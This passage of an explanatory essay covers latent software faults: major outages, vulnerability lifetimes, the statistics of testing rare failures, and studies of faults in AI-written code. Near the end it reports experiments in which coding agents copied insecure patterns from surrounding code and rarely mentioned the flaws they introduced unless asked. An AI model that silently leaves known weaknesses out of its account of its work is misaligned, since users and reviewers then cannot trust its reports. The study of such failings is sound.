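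Installing the update was slow as well. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool. A server that came back too early received all the requests that had piled up and froze again, so the engineers worked through the servers in groups and restored traffic gradually. By 07:20 UTC on 13 November, they had reversed the faulty change on part of the capacity. According to Microsoft, the active impact ended at 16:10 UTC, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because engineers could move their traffic to another gateway, but Exchange Online had too much traffic to move all of it.

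Microsoft said that no business emails were permanently lost, though some messages to long-inactive consumer mailboxes expired. Other losses are harder to count. IBTimes Australia reported cancelled operations and disrupted cancer referrals in British hospitals, and cited an estimate of about $7 billion in losses from the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy.

Nearly everything public about the cause comes from Microsoft, which had an interest in presenting the outage as a rare coincidence. Its planned repairs suggest that it is nevertheless preparing for similar failures. They include smaller failure zones, separate gateway capacity for different traffic, and load shedding, in which an overloaded server refuses some requests so it can keep handling the rest. These measures limit the damage from undiscovered faults, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

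### How long vulnerabilities stay in code

Outages are vivid examples of latent faults but provide poor statistics on them, because companies publish few of these faults. Security vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker can exploit, are better documented. Public databases list them, and in open-source projects anyone can look up the change that fixed each one.

The change that introduced a vulnerability is harder to find. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022) automatically estimated when such changes were made for a large number of vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Their method starts from the lines that the fix altered and looks up when programmers had last changed them. The estimate can be badly wrong for a single vulnerability, but the errors largely cancel out when averaged over a large sample.

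"How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?", a 2022 paper on open-source software, found that a vulnerability stayed in the code for about four years on average. The average ranged from roughly two years in Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser, to roughly seven in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. The average age of the vulnerabilities developers fixed each year was also rising, in part because the code itself was getting older. These figures describe human-written code, since the research predates the widespread use of coding agents.

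The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. With an average of four years, the share of vulnerabilities still in the code after *t* years would be

*e*<sup>−*t*/4</sup>.

If vulnerability lifetimes followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about four years, half of the vulnerabilities would be gone after about 2.8 years, 37% would remain after four and about 6% after eleven. A vulnerability that had survived for five years would be as likely to last another year as a new one, so code's age alone would be a poor reason to trust it.

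These figures are probably too low for vulnerabilities in general, because researchers can only measure the ones that somebody has found. They also don't show how long a typical fault takes to cause a failure, because they measure the time until developers fix a vulnerability, and many vulnerabilities never harm anyone.

NoisyTCP, a flaw in Linux, went unfixed for more than 11 years. A programmer introduced it on 3 October 2015, and the fix came on 3 November 2026, according to IT-Administrator's *NoisyTCP*. It lets an attacker crash a server remotely without logging in, and running a standard web server is enough to expose the machine. The flaw is a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations overlap in a particular way. Here they must overlap within a very short time, which almost never happens in ordinary traffic.

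The machine also affects how long the trigger takes. Hyunwoo Kim, the researcher who found the flaw, crashed virtual machines in five seconds to two minutes, as iTnews' *Kernel-crashing NoisyTCP bug sat in Linux for 11 years* reported. Crashing a quiet physical server took him about 14 hours, even though he had tuned the attack for it. The software that runs virtual machines can pause a virtual processor in the middle of an operation, which gives the attacker more time to hit the gap. A half-hour test on the physical server would almost certainly have passed. An attacker who knows about such a flaw can send the trigger instead of waiting for it.

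Another Linux flaw, which developers fixed in the same month, let someone with full control of a virtual machine read and change the memory of the physical computer running it, where other customers' data may be. It affected only computers with AMD processors, and only if the operator had enabled a setting that lets virtual machines run others inside them. According to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, a tutorial that relies on The Hacker News for this point, the flaw came from an incomplete fix for an earlier vulnerability in 2022.

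Fixes also introduced the faults at Microsoft and Cloudflare. This is worrying because people tend to install fixes quickly and with less suspicion than new features. Linux developers had even copied the 2022 fix into older versions of the system, which many operators keep because those versions change so little.

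## How a large number of machines changes the risk of a rare fault

An event that almost never happens on one machine can happen every day somewhere in a fleet of a million. Engineers measure exposure in machine-hours, where one machine-hour is one machine running the software for one hour. A developer who tries out the repaired export button for an afternoon gives it about four machine-hours of use. A fleet of a million machines accumulates the same amount in about 0.014 seconds.

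### What a clean trial can establish

A program can have a failure rate even though it usually does the same thing whenever it gets the same input in the same state. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that the randomness comes from outside the program. Customers and other systems send inputs in an order nobody can predict, and occasionally an input triggers a fault.

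Suppose each input has the same small chance *p* of causing a failure, and a machine handles *K* inputs an hour. The chance that the machine gets through *t* hours without a failure is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*Kt*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*Kpt*</sup>.

The product *Kp* is the failure rate *λ*, measured in failures per machine-hour. If machines fail independently, ten machines running for one hour provide as much evidence as one machine running for ten. The chance of no failure in *n* machine-hours is then *e*<sup>−*λn*</sup>.

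A trial without failures can't show that *λ* is zero, but it makes a high *λ* hard to believe, because a high *λ* would probably have caused a failure. By the usual convention, engineers reject any rate that would have given a clean trial less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies

*e*<sup>−*λn*</sup> = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

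Suppose a company runs a canary release on 1,000 machines for 24 hours and sees no failures. That makes 24,000 machine-hours, so the bound on *λ* is 3 ÷ 24,000, or 1.25 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. A machine failing at that rate would fail about once in eleven months, which many users would put up with. The company then releases the new version to a million machines, which run it for 30 days, or 720 hours each. Over those 720 million machine-hours, the fleet could see up to

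1.25 × 10<sup>−4</sup> × 7.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> = 90,000 failures.

The new version may have no faults, but a day without failures on 1,000 machines doesn't rule out tens of thousands of failures over the next month.

To bring the bound down to one expected failure in the month, the company would need a trial of 2.16 billion machine-hours without a failure. That would take about 247 years on 1,000 machines. On all million machines it would take 90 days, three times as long as the month of use it was meant to cover. The same ratio holds for a fleet of any size, because after *n* machine-hours of trial without a failure, the bound on expected failures in *m* machine-hours of use is 3*m*/*n*, which equals one when *n* is three times *m*.

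Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered how much confidence a clean trial should give someone with no other information. A person who starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely should put the chance of no failure in the next *m* machine-hours at

*n* ÷ (*n* + *m*).

Someone who knows only that a program ran for 24,000 machine-hours without failing should expect even odds of a failure in the next 24,000. A million machines run for that many hours in 86 seconds. Engineers usually know more. They may know that the change is small or that similar code has worked for years, and this can justify more confidence, but the extra confidence comes from that knowledge and not from the trial.

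A coding agent's own tests provide little evidence about rare faults. An hour of testing in one sandbox without a failure gives an upper bound of three failures per machine-hour. A developer could accumulate more machine-hours by running thousands of sandboxes at once, but the tests would still cover only inputs that somebody had thought of.

### Faults that a machine would meet once in 5,000 years

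Real software contains faults this rare. Adams (1984), a researcher at IBM, studied problems that customers had reported in the company's large software products, all written by people decades before coding agents existed. Adams estimated that about a third of the defects would each affect a single machine roughly once in 5,000 years.

Five thousand years is about 44 million hours. Across a million machines, such a defect would therefore appear every 44 hours on average, or about 16 times a month. The canary release on 1,000 machines would have about one chance in 1,800 of revealing it.

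Adams found that most of the benefit of removing defects came from fixing a small number of frequent ones, which tend to turn up early in a product's life. Fixes can also introduce new errors. For code with some hundreds of months of use, he advised the typical customer to repair most defects only after they caused trouble.

His advice is sensible for a single customer, who has about a one in 60,000 chance of encountering such a defect in a given month. That chance stays the same in a larger fleet, but more people are harmed, and the company that releases the software has to answer for all of them. Sixteen failures a month may be acceptable in a product that a million people find useful if each failure loses one unsaved document, but not if each gives a patient the wrong dose.

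### Why nobody can test for very high reliability

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see even one failure in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Such systems may have to keep the chance of failure below one in a billion over a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
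|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.14 million years |
| 10 | about 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

In 1993, aircraft engineers expected that cost would rarely let them test more than ten copies of a system. A fleet of a million machines could finish the same test in about 14 months, so a popular phone app can collect evidence that those engineers could not. But customers are using the app during the test, so they bear the risk that the test is supposed to measure.

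Some engineers hoped to avoid this problem by extrapolating. A program fails less often as a team finds and fixes its bugs, and a reliability growth model projects that trend forward. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after programmers removed one bug to 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after they removed 23 bugs. Finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining bugs cause failures less and less often.

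Programs that seldom run are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a program that handles one input a month could meet the same target after 16 days of testing if each test takes a tenth of a second. A team could, for example, put a monthly payroll program through centuries of simulated paydays before release. But somebody has to check whether each result is correct, which may take much longer than running the program. The simulated inputs also have to resemble the real ones.

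The international safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding class of safety software, but it also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that engineers can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

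### What staged release catches

Trials can't rule out rare faults, but they are very good at catching common ones. In a staged release, a new version goes to a small group of machines, then to larger and larger groups. Engineers often call these groups rings. Microsoft has described such a process for its cloud services. A change starts on internal test systems, then goes to the company's own staff, then to a slowly growing percentage of customers. It must pass automated health checks before each step, and the whole process takes more than a week.

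Here is how the one-day canary release on 1,000 machines would do against faults of different frequency.

| One machine fails about once every | Chance that the canary release reveals the fault | Failures in the fleet's first month if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours (six weeks) | almost 100% | 720,000 |
| 10,000 hours (14 months) | 91% | 72,000 |
| 24,000 hours (2.7 years) | 63% | 30,000 |
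| 100,000 hours (11 years) | 21% | 7,200 |
| 44 million hours (5,000 years) | 0.05% | 16 |

A fault that would cause hundreds of thousands of failures has almost no chance of getting through the canary release. The most dangerous faults are those of middling frequency. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives this result for software in general. A fault with rate *λ* goes unnoticed for *n* machine-hours with probability *e*<sup>−*λn*</sup>, so on average it adds *λe*<sup>−*λn*</sup> to the failure rate afterwards. This is greatest when *λ* = 1/*n*, where it equals 1/(*en*). In the example, the worst fault is one that occurs once every 24,000 machine-hours. It has a 37% chance of getting past the canary release and would then cause 30,000 failures, so the average is about 11,000.

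If a program starts with *N* faults, its average failure rate after *n* machine-hours is at most *N*/(*en*), however frequent or rare the faults are. Bishop and Bloomfield checked this against an experiment on three programs with a total of 31 known faults, and found decent support for it, since most of the times between failures were longer than the theory's minimum. But they knew *N* because the experiment was over, and a team about to release new code has to guess it, perhaps from the number of lines. The theory also assumes that somebody notices each fault at its first failure and fixes it immediately.

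Testing on more machines helps a great deal. Suppose the company adds a second day on 10,000 machines and a third on 100,000. The three days total about 2.7 million machine-hours, and if nothing fails, the bound on failures in the fleet's first month drops from 90,000 to about 800. The fault that occurs on a machine every 11 years would cause two or three failures on the second day and about 24 on the third, so engineers would have a fair chance of stopping the release before it reached every machine.

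They would have to recognise those failures, however, and computers also crash for reasons unrelated to the new version. If the machines already crash once every 1,000 hours, the canary group will have about 24 such crashes in one day, and chance alone will often move that number up or down by five. A fault that added two or three crashes would go unnoticed. Health checks may also miss wrong results. An export that leaves out an account finishes normally, so the health check passes and the customer gets an incomplete file.

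The calculation also applies to only one version of the program. When the team changes the code, some of the old evidence still applies to the parts that stayed the same, but the team has no running time for the new lines or their effects on the rest. A team that releases every day never has more than a day's experience with any complete version. If coding agents let engineers merge several times as much code, as Anthropic says they have at the company, either each release contains more untried changes or each version runs for less time. A faster schedule makes rollbacks easier, since each release contains less to undo, but it leaves less time for a fault that develops slowly to show up.

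### When machines fail together

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the machines fail independently and that the trial resembles later use. Neither assumption holds if a fault has a shared trigger, such as a date. Running the program on a thousand machines on the same Tuesday tests only one date. For faults like this, a clean one-day trial gives a bound of three such events per day, which is useless, and adding machines doesn't improve it. After 30 clean days, the bound is still one event every ten days.

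Independent failures and failures from a shared trigger also differ in timing. Spread evenly over the month, 90,000 independent failures come to 125 an hour across a million machines. A support team might keep up with those, and most customers could switch to another machine that still worked. A shared trigger may cause no failures for months and then stop every machine within minutes, including the spares.

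Even where failures are independent, the conditions of use change over time. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) examined faults in a large IBM operating system over the two years after its release and found that the mix of triggers exposing them changed. A trial in the first week therefore does not test the conditions that arise later.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

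CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Between sensor releases, the company sends out small files of detection rules written by its engineers to protect customers quickly against new attacks.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a sensor version introduced that February had a new type of rule defined with 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every rule used in the tests and in the first months of service had a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st place, so the sensor never had to read that input. The program that checked new rules also assumed 21 inputs, so it didn't catch the mismatch.

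On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in the 21st place of a list. When the sensor tried to read that value, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to the kind of enterprises that use CrowdStrike.

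The 3/*n* bound can mislead badly when its assumptions fail, as the months before the crash show. CrowdStrike put the first rule of the new type into service on 5 March. If a million machines had used such rules from then until 19 July, they would have run for about 3.3 billion machine-hours without this failure. The formula would put the failure rate below one in a billion machine-hours, close to what Butler and Finelli considered impossible to demonstrate by testing. But none of those hours had exercised the 21st input, so they gave no evidence about this fault.

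A canary release would almost certainly have caught the faulty rule, since an affected machine crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of routine notification. If the canary release had crashed a thousand machines, that would have been about 0.01% of the number that actually crashed.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike released the rule files without these stages or this choice. It emphasised that they contain configuration data, "not code", and it trusted its checking program and the good record of earlier rules. But a rule that changes what kernel software does can crash a computer just as new code can.

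The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Computers that were offline during that time were not affected. A machine that had crashed could not simply download the correction, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing rule files to one group of machines at a time, with a waiting period after each group, and has given customers more control over when they receive the files. Waiting delays protection against new attacks, but for a fault as common as this one, an hour's wait after release to a small group would have been enough to catch it.

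### A rollout in which the staging failed

Azure Active Directory, now called Entra ID, checks logins for Microsoft's services and for many other companies' applications. In 2020, Microsoft released changes to it through five rings over several days, starting with a test ring that held no customer data. On 28 September, engineers sent an update to that ring. The update crashed the service on startup, the kind of obvious fault a test ring should catch.

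According to Microsoft's analysis, reprinted in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis for this week's big Microsoft 365 login* (2020), the software that managed the rollout had a latent fault of its own, which made it misread the instructions about where the update should go and send it to all five rings at once. Monitoring raised the alarm within five minutes. Engineers found the cause after 37 minutes and started the automatic rollback, but the same fault had corrupted the records that the rollback needed. They had to reverse the update by hand, and service returned to normal for most customers only at 00:23 UTC, almost three hours after the start. During the incident, 17% of login attempts in the Americas and 81% in Europe succeeded, figures that also appear in Microsoft Japan's *RCA* (2020).

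Microsoft's early account, quoted in CRN's *Six Things To Know About the Latest Microsoft Cloud Outage*, had blamed "three separate and unrelated issues": the bad update, the staging failure and the rollback failure. The later analysis attributed the staging and rollback failures to one defect. Suppose staging fails in one rollout out of 1,000, and rollback fails in one attempt out of 1,000. Both will fail together once in a million rollouts if the failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if a single defect causes both. Two safeguards that depend on the same records may therefore provide little more protection than one.

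Microsoft repaired the defect and promised further protections for the rollout system. The login service failed again on 15 March 2021, before those protections were finished. An automatic process deleted a key that applications used to verify logins, even though engineers had marked the key to be kept. Turscak (2021), in *Notification*, reported Microsoft's explanation that the incident belonged to the same class of risk as the September one. The new protections already covered adding a key, but protection for removing one was not due until the middle of the year.

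The change went out in a public file that applications everywhere read, so no small group received it first. Microsoft restored the file after about two hours, but some storage systems had kept a copy of the faulty version, and the last of them recovered at 09:25 UTC the next day.

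## Faults found in released AI-written code, and why they recur

Most of the failures described so far came from code that people wrote or whose authorship is not public. To measure how AI-written code behaves after release, researchers first have to identify it. Some look for labels that coding tools leave in a project's history, and others guess from the style of the code. Both methods are often wrong, which affects nearly every figure below.

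### Vulnerabilities traced to AI-written commits

In May 2025, Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab started counting published vulnerabilities that AI-written code had introduced. It called the project the Vibe Security Radar, after "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program to an AI and lets it write most of the code.

According to the method page of the Vibe Security Radar, the researchers' software collects advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities) and looks for the commit that fixed each one. As Alexopoulos and colleagues did, it then traces the repaired lines back to the earlier commit that last changed them. If that commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a co-author note or a bot's email address, a language model examines both commits to assess whether the signed one caused the vulnerability. This last step matters because a signature covers a whole commit,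 as it did at Moonwell, and doesn't show who wrote a particular line.

The lab found six such vulnerabilities among those published in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The total was then 74, and Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, the project's public dashboard, later listed 78, 43 of them critical or high in severity, with coverage ending on 24 March. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* reported that the dashboard still had the same total and end date in September, so it has no later data to show whether the rise continued.

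One of the 78 was in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can instruct through chat services. Its owner could list the accounts allowed to use it on one such service, Feishu. The code should have checked only the sender's permanent account ID, but it also accepted a match with the display name, which anyone can change. An attacker could get in by using a listed ID as their display name. The program would have worked for honest users, so ordinary use would not have revealed the fault. The dashboard attributes the fault to Claude Code.

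Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count could be viewed as a lower bound and not as a ratio. A case without a signature may still involve AI, because Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace and developers can remove signatures. Claude Code tops the list mostly because it always leaves a signature. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appears to be largely vibe-coded, but the lab could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. Zhao estimated from such projects that the true total was five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases.

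The count can also make AI-written code look safer than it is. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories on the dashboard came with a fix, so the lab could trace about 11,200 at most, and 78 is 0.7% of those. Zhao also said that Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in February. Comparing these percentages is misleading because many of the vulnerabilities that developers fix today have been in the code since before coding agents existed. If vulnerabilities last four years on average, as they did in the open-source projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, developers fix about 6% of them in the first three months and 22% in the first year. The monthly count should therefore keep rising for years, even if agents introduce no more vulnerabilities per month than they do now.

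This delay doesn't explain a sixfold rise in two months. Agents were writing more code, and the lab may have been getting better at finding it. A single project can also affect the count, since half of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard were in OpenClaw.

Signatures can be wrong or missing for other reasons. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which searches for AI tools in commits that fix vulnerabilities, warns that such metadata is self-declared and that a tool's name can also be a person's name. Claude and Devin, for example, are first names. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that searching for only one kind of signature can undercount Claude Code's commits many times over.

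### Guessing authorship from style

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built a detector that recognises AI-written code by its style and so does not need signatures. They applied it to changes made from 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities.

The paper reports that near-identical insecure patterns recur in unrelated projects, and suggests this is because the projects' developers use the same models. It also reports that faults introduced by AI persist longer and spread to more files when review is shallow. Both claims are plausible and would matter a great deal here. But they appear in the abstract, and the main text gives no figures for either, so they are better treated as hypotheses.

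The detector is also weak. On a test set that was half AI-written and half human-written, it was right 71.8% of the time. Its published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 29% of the human files as AI-written. If *a* is the true share of AI-written files, the share it labels as AI is roughly

0.72*a* + 0.29(1 − *a*).

This comes to 29% when *a* is zero. Wang and colleagues give AI shares from 25% for Java to 45% for TypeScript, so the Java figure is below the 29% expected if no Java file were AI-written. They also attribute less than a quarter of the vulnerabilities to AI, and detector errors could account for all of those.

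The error rate may be higher on recent code. The researchers took their human samples from 2008 to 2010 to be sure they contained no AI-written code. Programming habits have changed since then, so a detector chosen and tuned on these samples may partly detect how new the code is. TypeScript, the language with the highest AI share, came out in 2012, so the human samples can't include any. The detector also attributed 60–68% of contributions to AI throughout 2022, although ChatGPT appeared late that year. The share then fell to around 55% in 2023 and 2024, while AI coding tools were spreading.

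Some of the findings about types of vulnerability may hold despite these problems. The detector labelled 50.7% of the files with incorrectly escaped output as AI-written, well above its error rate. The repaired export button would have this weakness if it copied a customer's text into a spreadsheet file without neutralising characters the spreadsheet would treat as a formula. AI-labelled and human-labelled vulnerabilities were about equally severe, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 out of 10. That could mean AI makes equally serious mistakes, or that the detector mixed up the two groups.

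Wang and colleagues report two results that are hard to reconcile. In their breakdown by programming language, AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes in every language, but in their breakdown by date, it fixes more than it introduces for most of the period.

### Merged changes by agents and by people

To compare agents with people, researchers need to follow code changes from both groups for the same length of time. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 files, collected in February 2024, whose comments credited an AI tool, mostly ChatGPT. A program that searches code for known weaknesses found none in 87.9% of them. Without a human group for comparison, it is hard to tell whether this is better or worse than what programmers would have written for the same purposes.

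*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 changes proposed by five coding agents with 4,027 proposed by people, all between December 2024 and July 2025 in public repositories with more than 100 stars. Kraishan followed the merged changes for 90 days and counted how many the projects reverted.

| Author | Changes proposed | Share merged | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed |
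|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would readily explain, and in opposite directions. Kraishan also searched the added lines for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones. Claude Code's figure was 9.5%, but its typical change was almost ten times as long as a person's and so had more room for such a pattern. Per line, its rate was only slightly above the human rate.

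These results count against the claim that agents' code generally goes wrong sooner than human code once a project has accepted it. They don't show that agents are as good as people at the same work, because nobody assigned the tasks at random. Developers may give agents the simpler and better-specified jobs, as Kraishan acknowledges. In the census of 180 million repositories, AI commits were also followed by human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. The researchers favor the explanation that developers use agents mainly for bug fixes and maintenance.

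The projects merged fewer than half of Copilot's proposals, so its revert rate reflects how well they screened the proposals as well as the quality of Copilot's code.

Ninety days is a short time in which to detect latent faults. Microsoft's July fix to its gateway servers ran for more than three months before it caused the November outage, so a study like this one would have counted it as a success. Kraishan identified reverts from later commit messages, which misses code that somebody rewrote without mentioning a revert.

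The changes labeled as human come from a public dataset called AIDev. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) warns that some of them may include code from agents. This would make the human and agent changes look more alike than they are, whichever are better.

The available comparison covers only early failures in popular public projects, with agents from the first half of 2025. Within those limits, the agents did about as well as people on average, and they differed more from one another than from people. Nobody has yet measured whether AI-written code contains more latent faults than human code for comparable work. Newer agents are much more capable, but developers may trust them with harder tasks and read less of what they write.

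### Outages blamed on AI-written code

There is even less public evidence about outages. In March 2026, press reports linked outages at Amazon to its engineers' use of AI, but Amazon denied that AI-written code was involved. This dispute was about code that might have been reviewed and released, unlike the Kiro dispute.

Both sides could be partly right. An engineer who follows an AI's bad advice can cause an outage without releasing any AI-written code, and a headline could still accurately call that outage "AI-related". Amazon can tell much better than reporters who wrote the code, but it has the same commercial interest as in the Kiro dispute. Its code, unlike Moonwell's, is private, so nobody outside the company can trace the failure to a commit as Georgia Tech does. The March outages are therefore not a confirmed case of AI-written code bringing down a large service, though Amazon's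 denial doesn't show that such cases are rare.

Surveys that ask engineers whether AI-written code has caused failures at their companies don't settle the question. Some are paid for by companies that sell tools for testing or checking code, which benefit from alarming answers. Respondents also have to know whether AI wrote the faulty lines, which is hard to tell even for researchers with full access to a project's history. Even if most engineers honestly answered "yes", that would not give a failure rate, because a company that releases thousands of changes will probably have some bad ones whether AI or people wrote them.

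### How agents copy faults from the code around them

A released fault can also affect code written later. Before an agent adds a function, it usually reads similar functions in the project and follows their example. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether agents copy faults from the existing code too.

In their first experiment, agents built a web application from a written specification, in a folder next to other finished applications that it did not depend on. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The researchers prepared secure and insecure versions of the neighbouring applications, then ran known attacks against the ones the agents built. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours reduced the share of applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4.

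The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from real projects in C and C++, languages in which a program can easily read or write memory it should not. The researchers removed code that had once contained such a vulnerability and asked the agent to replace it. Similar code elsewhere in the project had the necessary safeguard, such as a check that data fits in the memory reserved for it, in one version but not the other. The researchers then tested the finished program with an input known to trigger the old vulnerability. The agents' success rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower with the insecure examples. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 91% to 42%.

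The two averages have different baselines. The 3.4-point figure is for insecure neighbours compared with none, while the 35.4-point figure is for insecure examples compared with secure ones. With secure neighbours as the baseline, the figure for the web applications is 7.8 points. The remaining difference makes sense, because the agents had to read the surrounding C and C++ code to do the task but could ignore the neighbouring applications.

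The agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than simply becoming careless around bad code. When the neighbouring code had vulnerabilities that could not occur in the new application, the application's security changed little. Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. A warning about copying bugs, or a general reminder about security, reduced it to between 11 and 32. In the web tasks, agents warned about copying bugs also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the project's style.

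The researchers later asked three of the agents whether their vulnerable C and C++ code contained any bugs, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The agents had rarely mentioned such flaws unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and three of the five agents never did. The researchers did not ask about secure solutions, so we don't know how often an agent would report the flaw in code that didn't have it.

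In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it said it had followed similar code elsewhere in the project that had the same weakness. An agent's explanation is weak evidence of what produced its code, but the experiment independently supports this one, because the two versions of a task differed only in the surrounding code.

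Sun and colleagues worry about a cycle in which each vulnerability that a project accepts becomes a template for more. They tested only one step of it, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Let *x* be the share of a project's examples that are insecure. Suppose the agent's failure rate rises in a straight line from 9% when no example is insecure to 58% when all of them are, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results would suggest. If agents write all the new code and nobody repairs anything, *x* settles where

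*x* = 0.09 + 0.49*x*, so *x* ≈ 0.18.

Copying would then double the share of insecure code, from 9% to 18%, where it would level off. A project that started above 18% would slowly improve. The straight line is a guess. The researchers also chose places where a vulnerability had already occurred and the project contained similar code. Only 253 of the 804 vulnerabilities they screened had such code nearby, so the effect on a typical function is probably smaller.

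The experiments had no human participants. Programmers also copy from the code around them and spread faults this way. An agent can copy a fault into many more places in a day than a programmer can.

### Why separately written programs share faults

Copying within a project doesn't explain why the same fault would turn up in projects that have never shared code. Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when some proposed N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a majority will almost never be wrong at the same time.

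Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 with 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes this result and the later theory. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such shared failures to programmers reading an ambiguous specification in the same way, choosing similar designs and reasoning alike.

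Eckhardt and Lee's theory shows why separate work isn't enough. Let *θ* be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input. It is close to zero for easy inputs and higher for hard ones. Averaged over all inputs, one version fails with probability E[*θ*], and two separately written versions both fail with probability

E[*θ*<sup>2</sup>] = E[*θ*]<sup>2</sup> + Var(*θ*).

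The first term is what the joint failure rate would be if versions failed independently. The second is the variance of *θ*, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that on one input in 1,000, half of all programmers' code fails, and that nobody's code fails on the rest. Each version then fails on average once in 2,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in 4 million inputs, but here they do so once in 4,000. The second version catches far fewer of the first one's failures than it would under independence, but it still catches half, and Hatton later argued that multiple versions can be worth having for this reason.

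AI models probably make this worse, because thousands of unrelated projects may use the same one. Panorama points out that the model can then repeat one bad pattern in all of them. Using a different model for each project would help only if the models made different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers in two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, about double the baseline rate or more. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so better models will not necessarily be more varied. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link between them, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

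*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure from a test of 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote among all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

These tests offer a fixed set of answers, while a function can be wrong in many more ways, so models may agree less often when they write faulty code. But two models can also write different code that fails on the same input, as Knight and Leveson's students did. The percentages don't apply to software, though they are a good reason not to assume that two models' mistakes are independent.

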